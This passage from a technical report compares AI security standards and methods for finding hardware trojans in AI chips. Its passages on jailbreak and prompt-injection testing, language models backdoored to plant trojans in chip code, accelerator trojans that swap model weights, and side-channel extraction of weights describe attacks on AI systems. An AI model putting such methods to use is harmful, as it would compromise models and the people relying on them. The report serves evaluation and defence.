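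The standard requires assessors to run both white-box and black-box attacks on discriminative algorithms. The white-box procedure has eight steps, from loading the test data to calculating the results, and amounts to the gradient attacks described in the previous section. For generative algorithms, the standard calls for tests with prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. It doesn't name particular attack programs or limit how far an input may change or how many attempts the attacker gets, so two competent laboratories could give the same classifier different grades.

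It does give thresholds for four grades:

| Measure | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (discriminative only) | over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| Refusal rate (generative only) | under 30% | 30% or more | 90% or more | 95% or more |
| Agreement between a stolen copy and the original | over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
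| Average queries per successful attack | under 5 | 5 or more | 10 or more | 30 or more |

These figures are examples, and assessors should set their own to suit the application. The explanatory note gives no reasons for them, and some are hard to defend. The basic grade has no minimum, so a classifier that attackers fool every time still qualifies. The strict grade requires an average of only 30 queries per successful attack. A program could send that many in seconds, and recent black-box methods may use several hundred.

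Measuring theft by how often the copy agrees with the original penalizes classifiers with few classes. A copy that always gives the original's most common answer will agree with it at least 1/k of the time, where k is the number of classes. A spam filter has two classes, so even this copy scores at least 50%, and any sensible attempt at theft leaves the filter in the basic grade. A classifier needs at least 20 classes to get down to 5% against such a copy. The grade also depends on the assessor's skill, since an assessor who builds a worse copy will give the classifier a better grade.

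For generative models, the example thresholds include a refusal rate but no success rate for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The assessor has to test those attacks and report on the defences, but the results don't affect the example grades. None of the four measures penalises a model for refusing ordinary requests. The standard excludes time-outs from the refusal rate, so they can't improve a model's score.

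An annex gives a worked example of how an assessor combines the results. A text model refused 96% of forbidden questions, and a copy trained on its outputs agreed with it 5% of the time. The assessor turned these results into scores of 96 and 95 and gave them equal weight, after three rounds of consultation with five experts. The average of 95.5 put the model in the strict grade, which starts at 75.

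The same averaging can give a weaker model too high a grade. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of forbidden questions and a copy agrees with it 25% of the time. Each result on its own earns only the standard grade. Scored as in the example, the results are 80 and 75, which average 77.5. The model as a whole then gets the strict grade even though it answers one forbidden question in five, so a buyer should ask for the separate results.

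The assessors can also vary. In the annex's example, they come from the development team during development, and a third party runs the tests before release. The standard also requires providers of discriminative algorithms to encrypt stored weights and protect the hardware, but it has no procedure for testing chips. Another Chinese association standard, T/CSAC 024—2025, covers chip testing.

### The AI Act

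Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act sets no maximum success rate for these attacks, but it requires providers to state in a system's instructions the level of cybersecurity to which they tested it.

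As of December 2026, this duty doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

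Developers of general-purpose models have had duties for longer. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, and must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The testing duty is aimed at large-scale harm, so it clearly covers a jailbreak that extracts help with a biological weapon but probably not an injection that spoils one contract summary.

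Neither article explains how to run a test. The EU intends harmonised standards to do this for high-risk systems. Once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of these standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Parliament's note records only one standard published by October 2026, on quality management.

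The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Its public comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry from the German standards body DIN. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15. Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team testing, in which people play the attacker. The chapter also has clauses on what the attacker is assumed to know and on acceptance criteria. According to the abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions, which might make it stricter than anything else in Europe.

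CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that their AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive outcome, so the final text may come quickly. In that case, they would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. This is understandable given the delays, but the first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers had already pointed out.

By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice instead. The Parliament's note points out that the code can't give developers the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

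### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a third European standards organisation, already has a finished standard. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, contains 13 principles. The standard grew out of British government guidance, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and ETSI adopted it as a European standard in December 2025.

In ETSI's vocabulary, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers *shall* ensure that every model they release has been security tested, and the organisations that deploy it *shall* test it again before deployment. But they *should* use independent testers, and developers *should* repeat the evaluation after a major update. A company could therefore meet the baseline with its own staff and without retesting a heavily revised model. The standard contains no list of required attacks and no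 pass mark. Its recommended threat modelling includes poisoning and membership inference, and it states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place.

Some of its most useful requirements concern documentation rather than attacks. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so the hospital in the opening section can check that its copy of the weights is the one the developer released. They must also record where their public training data came from, because anyone who discovers poisoning will probably do so after training.

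EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, although ETSI presents it as a way to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A company that follows the standard will have some good evidence to show a regulator, but no legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

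### International and American guidance

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard still in draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It can help an organisation recognise threats and choose defences, but it doesn't set requirements against which a laboratory could certify a model.

NIST's guidance is voluntary too. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is final, describes attacks and defences but doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. NIST also issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025, and ETSI has mapped its own requirements to that profile.

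### Do checklists reward the wrong thing?

A company that knows which attacks a test contains can train its model to resist exactly those. Certification based on a fixed test would have favoured the prompt injection defences in the previous section that did well against fixed attacks but poorly against adaptive ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) lists strong, adaptive attacks among the essentials of a good evaluation. It also says that regulatory frameworks and standards provide no direct technical assurance of robustness.

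Standards are also slow to reflect new developments. *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), SAC/TC 260's draft of what became GB/T 42888, dates from July 2021. The final standard took effect more than two and a half years later, and ChatGPT appeared in between. EN 304 223 still refers readers to an edition of NIST's taxonomy that NIST had replaced before ETSI adopted the standard. A list of attacks in either standard would have been out of date when the standard took effect.

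Standards bodies say they don't intend the list to be fixed. ETSI describes its standard as ready to evolve with new security risks. The Sichuan standard is more concrete: it requires providers to keep a library of test attacks under version control, follow reports of new threats, run red-team exercises and add new attacks promptly. The assessor then inspects the library, its change history and the exercise reports. The draft prEN 18282 also has a clause on which events in a system's life should trigger testing.

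This addresses the complaint about age well, but the complaint about adaptation only partly. Even a library that grows every week consists of attacks devised against other systems, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the specific defence they are trying to break. Red-team exercises come closer to adaptive attacks if the team is skilled and has enough time, but the Sichuan standard sets no minimum for skill or time.

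An open-ended list also makes the pass mark harder to interpret. A 5% success rate against a weak library earns a higher grade than 10% against a strong one, even though it is a worse result. If the developer also chooses the assessors, it has a reason to keep its library weak.

Disclosure is probably the most practical remedy. Tekeste and colleagues recommend that researchers specify how they configured their attacks, disclose the limits on queries and computation, and report both ordinary and robust accuracy under equal budgets. A standard could require the same of every assessment without naming specific attacks, so it would become outdated much more slowly. Buyers could then compare two products, or at least see when the tests were too different to compare.

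### The instruments compared

In the table, "binding" refers to the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who tests? | Does it specify attacks? | Is there a pass mark? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 42888-2023 | No, but separate Chinese rules require some providers to assess their algorithms | Provider; regulators may use it as a reference | It gives assessment methods | Two levels of requirements | It creates no legal duty to publish |
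| T/CSAS 0030—2025 | No | Developer's team or a third party | By type, without set attack programs or budgets | Example thresholds for four grades | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly the provider | By type | No | Instructions must state the tested level of cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | No | No | Developer must document tests; no general duty to publish them |
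| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft | Mainly the provider, in support of Article 15 | By type | Has a clause on acceptance criteria | Has clauses on documentation and instructions for use |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Developer and deploying organisation; independent testers recommended | No required list | No | Developer should share findings with the deploying organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No, guidance | No required tester | Guidance on threats | No | No duty to publish |
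| NIST taxonomy | No, guidance | No required tester | Describes attacks without requiring them | No | No duty to publish |

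## How are flaws and planted circuits found before a chip is sold?

A model that passes every test in those standards can still leak its weights or give wrong answers if the chip it runs on has a flaw. Some flaws are design mistakes, and others are hardware trojans that someone added on purpose. A finished circuit can't be patched the way software can, so it is best to find flaws early.

### From specification to package

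A chip starts as a specification, which states what the chip should do and, ideally, what it must never do. Engineers then write design code, which describes the chip's behaviour in a language such as Verilog. They also buy ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. Software turns the code and blocks into a network of standard cells, which are small circuits from a catalogue that each do a simple job. It then turns that network into a layout, a drawing of every cell and wire. Most chip companies own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which makes the silicon. The silicon then goes into a package, which in a large AI accelerator also holds stacks of memory.

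| Stage | Who could introduce a flaw? | What could catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An architect who forgets or weakens a requirement | Review against a threat model |
| Design code | An engineer, or an AI tool that writes code | Code review, simulation, fuzzing, formal proof |
| Purchased blocks | The vendor | The same checks, if the vendor supplies readable code |
| Layout | A layout engineer, compromised design software, or someone who intercepts the files | Software that checks the layout against the code; signatures on the files |
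| Fabrication | A foundry employee, or the foundry itself | Microscope images compared with the layout; electrical tests |
| Packaging | The packaging company or the memory supplier | X-ray images; electrical tests |

A single dishonest party is often enough to plant a hardware trojan, according to Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) in *Evil from Within*. An engineer can also plant one unknowingly by accepting code from a compromised language model. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) studies models that write Verilog and contain a backdoor, so that a trigger in the request makes them add a trojan to the code. The paper's defence assumes that attackers hide the trigger in parts of the request that don't describe what the circuit does, and it leaves triggers in the functional requirements to future work.

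Most of these checks compare the chip with an earlier description of it. If a purchased block already contained a trojan, the code, layout and silicon will all contain it, so the comparisons will find no mismatch.

### Checking the design code

The oldest method is for people to read the code. Outsiders can do this too if the design is open, as they did with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust (the part of a chip that every later security check relies on). Reviewers are good at noticing things that don't belong in a design. Design & Reuse's *Hardware security verification must go beyond functional testing* (2026), a blog post by Elliott of the chip design company Arteris, gives the example of an undocumented debug port. A chip with such a port can boot Linux and meet its performance targets, so it would pass tests of its intended functions.

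In simulation, engineers run the design code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs automatically, often keeping and altering the ones that reach new parts of the design. Both methods can find a flaw only if one of the inputs exposes it.

Formal verification covers all possible inputs. The engineer states a property, and a program called a solver either proves it or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks it. Large circuits are hard to verify this way because the number of possible states doubles with each bit of storage. A circuit with 300 bits can in principle be in 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers don't list the states individually, but Badawy (2024), in *TrojanWhisper*, still names this growth as the main limit on formal methods. Engineers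 often settle for bounded model checking, which covers only a set number of clock cycles and misses any trojan that activates later.

Engineers can also track where secret data flows. A tool tags the secret and every value it could influence. If a tag reaches a public output, there may be a leak. Crude rules cause false alarms because they tag too much. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so a secret on the other input has no effect, but a crude rule still tags the output. More precise rules avoid such false alarms but take more computation.

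### Can a debug port read the key?

Suppose a small chip has eight registers, numbered 0 to 7, and keeps a secret key in register 7. Engineers use a debug port to read the registers when something goes wrong. The designer blocks the port from reading register 7 and wants to prove that the port can never reveal the key.

An obvious property, "the port's output never equals the key", is both too weak and too strict. A port that returned the key with every bit flipped would satisfy it, and reading another register through the port would violate it if that register happened to hold the same number.

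A better version imagines two copies of the chip that are identical except for the key, and gives both the same inputs:

for all keys k and k′, all inputs u and all times t: D(k, u, t) = D(k′, u, t)

Here D is what the debug port shows. If changing the key never changes D, then the port reveals nothing about the key.

Now suppose the chip has an instruction for copying one register to another. The solver finds a two-step counterexample that copies register 7 to register 2 and then reads register 2. The designer forbids copying from register 7 and runs the solver again. This time it can prove the property by induction. The two copies of the chip start with the same contents in registers 0 to 6, and no permitted instruction lets register 7 affect those registers or the port, so they still match after every step.

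This chip is useless because nothing can use the key. A real chip encrypts data with the key, so the encrypted result depends on it. If the port can read that result, the property fails even though the design is fine. The designer therefore has to make an exception for the encryption circuit's output. The proof no longer covers whatever passes through that exception, so it would miss a trojan that wrote the unencrypted key to that output.

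The proof has other gaps. It covers the debug port but not the network connection or a status light, and it doesn't help if the firmware leaves a second copy of the key in register 3. It models signals as ones and zeros, so it doesn't cover power use that varies with the key or voltage disturbances that make a chip skip a check. Laboratories exploit both on finished chips. The proof also applies only to the design code, so someone who changes the layout afterwards can still reconnect the port to register 7.

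### Triggers and effects

Most hardware trojans have a trigger and a payload, as Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular sequence of data, and activates the payload, which does the harm. Their own trojans leak secrets, corrupt calculations or waste power. Other trojans disable the chip or give ordinary programs the privileges of the operating system.

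Tests rarely set off a trojan because their inputs are unlikely to match its trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three particular bytes, three random bytes match it about once in 16.8 million tries, so a simulation with a million random bytes would have a 6% chance of hitting it. With a 16-byte trigger, a tester who tried a billion sequences per second would need about 10²² years.

Even if a test triggers the trojan, engineers still have to notice its effect. Factories test finished chips for defects such as broken wires, but Knechtel and colleagues note that these tests aren't much help in finding a rare extra function. An added circuit draws some power, so engineers can compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a clean one. But if they distrust the foundry, they have no chip they know is clean, and normal variation between chips can hide a small circuit.

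Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan for machine learning into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. It does nothing until someone programs it, since the chip's makers can't know which model a customer will run. An attacker who has a copy of the model works out a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible and loads the new values into the trojan. The trojan then detects the model's weights as they stream into the accelerator and replaces some of them just before the calculation.

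In the demonstration, the trojan replaced 30 weights in a traffic sign classifier, which then read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever the image contained a trigger pattern covering 6.25% of it. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Checking the stored weights against a hash doesn't detect the attack, because the weights change only inside the chip. The 30 weights were 0.069% of the total, so the classifier had only about 43,000. A backdoor in a large language model might need many more replacements than a trojan can store. The attacker also needs access to the chip twice, before it leaves the factory and again after a customer installs it. Warnecke and colleagues reasonably expect such an attacker to be a state or a multinational company.

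### Has AI ended hardware backdoors?

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Florida's AI tool of the same name as an assistant that supports engineers' existing methods. A July 2026 headline on the Russian news site SecurityLab made a stronger claim, that hardware backdoors were finished because the new tool finds them in seconds.

VeriChat answers questions about chip security by searching a library of 28,221 articles and the web. It is supposed to decline to answer if it can't find enough evidence. It can also run free design tools on code the user uploads. These tools check the syntax, list the circuit's components, simulate the circuit and try to prove properties of it.

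The paper's demonstration uses a block of an encryption circuit in which the team had planted a trojan. After a three-byte trigger, the block sent out the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time. VeriChat identified seven bits of storage that the block didn't need. It then wrote a simulation that included the trigger, and the key leaked over eight clock cycles. It also wrote a property requiring the light to stay off and used bounded model checking to find a violation. This took three attempts, because the first two included badly chosen properties.

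The solver reported the violation at step 1, but a chip that takes in one byte per cycle would need at least three cycles after a reset to receive the trigger. The solver may therefore have started from a state that a real chip would never be in. The simulation had already exposed the leak, so the trojan was real, but an engineer would want to rerun the proof from a proper reset.

Saha and colleagues measured the quality of VeriChat's answers in several ways:

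| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims that a human expert judged correct | 40 questions | 87.73% |
| Refusals to explain invented technology | 25 prompts | 92% |
| Facts in the reference answers that its search found | 150 questions from 25 researchers | 76.40% |

About one in eight of VeriChat's factual claims was wrong, and it accepted two of the 25 fabrications. It still did better than the eight commercial chatbots in the comparison, by more than 23 percentage points on factual claims. It ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a version with newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

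None of these figures is a detection rate for trojans. The evidence for detection is that VeriChat found one trojan, which its own developers had planted, and one success in one attempt is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 5%. The paper also reports no trials on clean designs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The trigger was fairly easy to hit. A finished chip receiving a billion random bytes per second would almost certainly set it off within a tenth of a second, although a tester would still have to watch the light to notice. Even SecurityLab's article says, below its headline, that VeriChat's ability to find unknown attacks is untested.

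Badawy reports detection rates for language models reading design code. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan in the basic test without a false alarm. When Badawy altered the code, Gemini still found them all, but GPT-4o missed one in seven. Llama 3.1 also missed one in seven, and a third of its alarms were false. Because these models are from 2024, the misses matter less than the fact that altering the code caused them. An attacker can keep rewriting a trojan until the detector misses it, much as adaptive attackers rewrite prompt injections. Tools that read design code also can't find a trojan that someone adds at the foundry.

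### Adding a trojan at the foundry

Knechtel and colleagues ran a contest to see how hard it would be to add trojans to a chip's layout, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre (nm) manufacturing process. Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes. Four teams with 23 designers in total reworked the layouts of six encryption circuits to leave as little room as possible for extra cells and wires. Three attackers then tried to add 36 trojans.

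In their most aggressive mode, the attackers freed up space by removing or shrinking parts that the circuit didn't strictly need. Knechtel and colleagues report that this got every trojan into every protected layout. Most of the resulting layouts broke manufacturing rules, such as the minimum spacing between wires, and an attacker would have to fix these violations before a factory could make the chip. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the best three teams' layouts. They avoided all violations in 18 of 108 combinations of trojan and team. Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes, so a tightly packed layout makes inserting a trojan harder but doesn't prevent it.

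### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct way to find out what the foundry made is to inspect the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023). They assume that the original layout is clean and that the danger comes from manufacturing and transport.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team already had the chips and couldn't add trojans to them, so Moos altered the layouts instead. He made ten changes in each layout, at random positions that the rest of the team didn't know. To find them, the team removed silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, and took thousands of pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then lined up the pictures with the layout and cut out each cell. Where the layout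 showed only filler, the software looked for vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots and indicate a working cell. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of its type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
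| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Its main weakness, which the overall rate doesn't show, is that it missed half of the replaced cells on the most advanced chip. It found all 18 replaced cells on the other three chips, but with so small a sample, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule implies that the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. Random changes are also an easier test than a real attack, since an attacker would choose the cells that are hardest to tell apart.

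### Different circuits that look the same

Puschner and colleagues hoped that better pictures and software would find the remaining changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same images. The team, also from Bochum's Max Planck institute and its partners, averaged 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise and recorded where the vias were. It then scored how closely the vias matched in every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that all the vias match.

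The average score was between 0.35 and 0.373 for the three older processes but 0.5 for 28 nm. At 28 nm, five pairs of cell types scored 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. Sharper pictures of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical places.

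The new method found every change in the 2023 test, including the three that the original software had missed. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips but substantially more on the 65 nm one, where it misidentified bright specks as vias. That detection rate doesn't extend to attacks that swap cells that look identical. To show this, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, without moving any wires. They didn't manufacture the chip. The backdoor also has no trigger, so a test that tried to read protected memory would expose it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

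Designers can make such swaps visible by avoiding cells that have a lookalike. Banning all nine such cell types at 28 nm made the test processor only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues recommend this as standard practice, along with strict control of the layout files and routine electrical tests, and reserve microscope inspection for chips that justify the cost. These measures do not stop a foundry from changing the chemical treatment of the silicon instead of swapping cells. More elaborate microscopy can sometimes reveal such changes, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

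### Would this work on an AI accelerator?

NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly 800 square millimetres, more than 800 times the area of the 28 nm test chip. One microscope working at the speed used for the test chip would need about three and a half years to photograph it, and the original software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. A laboratory could use several microscopes and better software, but the H100's features are also much smaller and need sharper images. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Project SyPASS*, a German project on trojan detection, lists among its challenges structures and layers under 10 nm thick, image stability and huge quantities of data. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in the most advanced processes, though they have measured nothing below 28 nm.

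A three-dimensional imaging method in EDFA (2026), a magazine on chip failures, automatically compares microscope slices with the design file. Its algorithm finds only missing connections, so it would not detect a trojan that adds them. An inspector would also need images and layouts for the separate chips in the stacked memory.

Inspection destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. A sample can still reveal a trojan in the masks, because a foundry normally prints a whole production run from one set of masks and every chip would contain the trojan. If an attacker altered only some of the chips, however, a buyer would have to destroy about 300 and find no trojan in any of them to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were altered. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million, not including the microscopes.

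Proofs are more promising for the circuits in an accelerator that store keys, control debug access and check firmware. These circuits are small compared with the whole chip, and a flaw in them would do the most damage. An accelerator also contains many copies of the same arithmetic unit, so engineers can verify the design of one copy thoroughly. An inspector can also compare pictures of the copies, which would reveal a trojan in one of them but not a trojan present in all of them.

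A buyer can do hardly any of this alone. The manufacturer keeps the design code and the layout secret, so the buyer has no reference design to compare the pictures with. The buyer could compare several chips with each other, but this would not reveal a trojan present in all of them. Getting the layout from the manufacturer would help a buyer who distrusts the foundry. It would help much less if the buyer distrusts the manufacturer, as governments do when they suspect that a foreign chip contains a backdoor, because the layout itself could include the trojan.

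## How does a laboratory test a finished AI chip?

A buyer who can't get a chip's layout can still pay a laboratory to test the finished product. Engineers try to gain access through the debug ports, check whether the chip will run altered firmware, record its electrical emissions, and disturb its power supply to see what goes wrong. They can do most of this without the design files, although the work goes faster if the manufacturer helps.

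The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) has published a standard, *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (T/CSAC 024—2025), which took effect on 28 May 2026. It contains 19 requirements in seven areas and gives a test method for each. Eleven requirements are mandatory and eight are recommended. A chip can conform to the standard even if it fails the recommended tests or its maker declines them.

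### Mandatory and recommended tests

| Area | What the tester does for mandatory items | What the tester does for recommended items |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks that the chip has a unique identity | Verifies the chip's identity certificate; runs side-channel and fault injection tests |
| Interfaces | Checks that debug ports can be closed; looks for ports that bypass the chip's protections; tries to evade or guess the login | No items |
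| Firmware | Scans for known serious flaws; interrupts an update; offers the chip altered and outdated firmware | Alters the startup firmware and restarts the chip; tries to change that firmware while the chip is running |
| Secure storage | Tries to read or change stored keys | No items |
| Cryptography | Asks for a certificate from the national cryptography authority | No items |
| Fault detection | Simulates a power loss, a broken link and damaged firmware, then looks for an alarm or log entry | No items |
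| Data protection | No items | Tries to change or export the root key; uses it to encrypt a model; attacks the TEE through the operating system, the hypervisor or a physical probe |

In the mandatory firmware tests, the tester alters an update and checks that the chip rejects it, then builds an update with a lower version number and tries to install it. Rejecting the older version, called rollback protection, stops an attacker from reinstalling firmware with a known flaw. The tester also cuts the power during an update, and the chip must then repair its firmware and start normally. The interface tests could catch undocumented debug ports that a functional test misses.

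Other mandatory items need hardly any testing. The manufacturer can show that the chip has a unique identity just by supplying a document, and the tester checks the cryptography only by asking for a certificate. The firmware scan covers serious flaws that have been public for more than six months, so a chip can pass with one that became public five months ago.

The recommended items are mostly harder to meet, and they matter most when the attacker has physical access to the chip or controls the host. For example, a conforming chip must check every update, but secure boot, which checks the firmware at startup, is only recommended. An attacker could therefore bypass the update process, write malicious firmware directly to the chip's storage, and get the chip to run it. A conforming chip could also lack a TEE and leak its keys through its power use.

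Five chipmakers (Huawei, Enflame, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head) are among the 23 organisations that drafted the standard. They know well what such chips can do, but they also had a reason to keep the hardest tests optional. The standard doesn't explain how the drafters decided which tests to make optional. A buyer should ask which of the eight recommended tests a chip passed, since conformity doesn't require any of them.

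### Side-channel testing

A circuit's power use and the electromagnetic field around it both depend slightly on the data it handles. A trace is a recording of either one during a single operation. One trace is usually too noisy to reveal much, so engineers collect many and look for a pattern.

The Chinese standard calls for at least 100,000 recordings taken while the chip uses its root key to encrypt or decrypt data or to derive other keys. The manufacturer must supply a signal that marks the exact moment of the operation and tell the tester where on the chip it happens. The tester then decides whether the key or other sensitive information leaks. The standard sets no statistical method or threshold for this decision, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions from the same recordings.

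The customary method is a t-test. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, describe the version known as "fixed versus random". The tester records one group of traces with the same secret value every time and another group with a random secret value each time, and keeps everything else the same. For each moment in the recording, the tester calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

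Here m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 marks a possible leak.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the average signal is 50.0 in one group and 50.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. With 50,000 traces in each group, the standard's minimum, the absolute value of t is about 3.2 and the chip passes. With 200,000, it is about 6.3 and the chip fails.

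Even if nothing leaks, t crosses the threshold by chance at about one moment in 150,000. Some of Horvath and colleagues' traces had 400,000 moments, so two or three false alarms in a comparison would be normal. A careful tester repeats the experiment and keeps only the moments at which t crosses the threshold both times.

A leak that remains after this check shows that the signal depends on the secret, but working out the secret from the signal may take far more traces or be impossible in practice.

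A clean result is harder to interpret, because the tester may have measured the wrong thing. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, Horvath and colleagues at first found no signal from the GPU on the surface of the chip. They found one at some nearby capacitors, and later on the chip itself with a probe sensitive to higher frequencies. A laboratory that had tested only the chip's surface with the first probe might have passed the chip.

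ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that a chip well protected against power analysis may still leak information through its electromagnetic field. It also warns that some protections work against simple statistical attacks but fail when the attacker combines several points from the same trace.

### Can emissions reveal a model?

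Horvath and colleagues then recovered part of a neural network from two of these small computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Companies build such devices into cameras, drones and vehicles, where an attacker can often get hold of them. The team removed the heat sink and placed a probe beside capacitors near the chip. The team also assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and inputs and has an identical device to practise on.

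The attack exploits how a chip adds up a long sum. The chip multiplies an input by a weight, adds the result to a running total, and moves on to the next weight. An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far can guess the next weight, calculate the new total, and predict how many of its bits will be 1, or how many will flip. The attacker does this for every plausible value of the weight (about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight) and compares each set of predictions with the traces. The correct guess should match best. The attacker can then calculate the new total and start on the next weight.

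On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier, using up to 20 million traces that took ten days to collect. On the Orin Nano, it recovered 316 weights from the first layer with up to 3 million traces. Weights in later layers on that device are much harder to recover because the chip adds four products at once. The attacker has to either guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, or find inputs that set three of the four products to zero.

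The team lacked the computing power to extract the rest of the classifier, but believes that a well-funded company or state could do it. Once the traces were ready, each weight took five or six minutes to compute. At five minutes per weight, one machine would need about 76,000 years to extract a language model with 8 billion weights. The work is easy to divide, but even 10,000 machines would need more than seven years, not counting the extra difficulty of later layers.

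*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) treats weights as a different kind of secret from a cryptographic key. A key is short and fixed in length, whereas a network may have billions of weights, and the amount they leak varies by layer. These differences make the weights harder to steal in full, but they also make leaks harder to test for and prevent.

The Chinese standard's side-channel test would probably miss an attack like this one, because it covers only operations with the root key. A chip could keep that key secret and still leak every weight during ordinary calculations. Even if a laboratory extended the test to weights, the result would also depend on the method of analysis. On the Jetson Nano, a t-test could show that a weight leaked with about 30,000 traces, but recovering weights took up to 20 million. With 100,000 traces, a tester using the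 t-test would have found the leak, but one trying to recover the weight might have found nothing and passed the chip.

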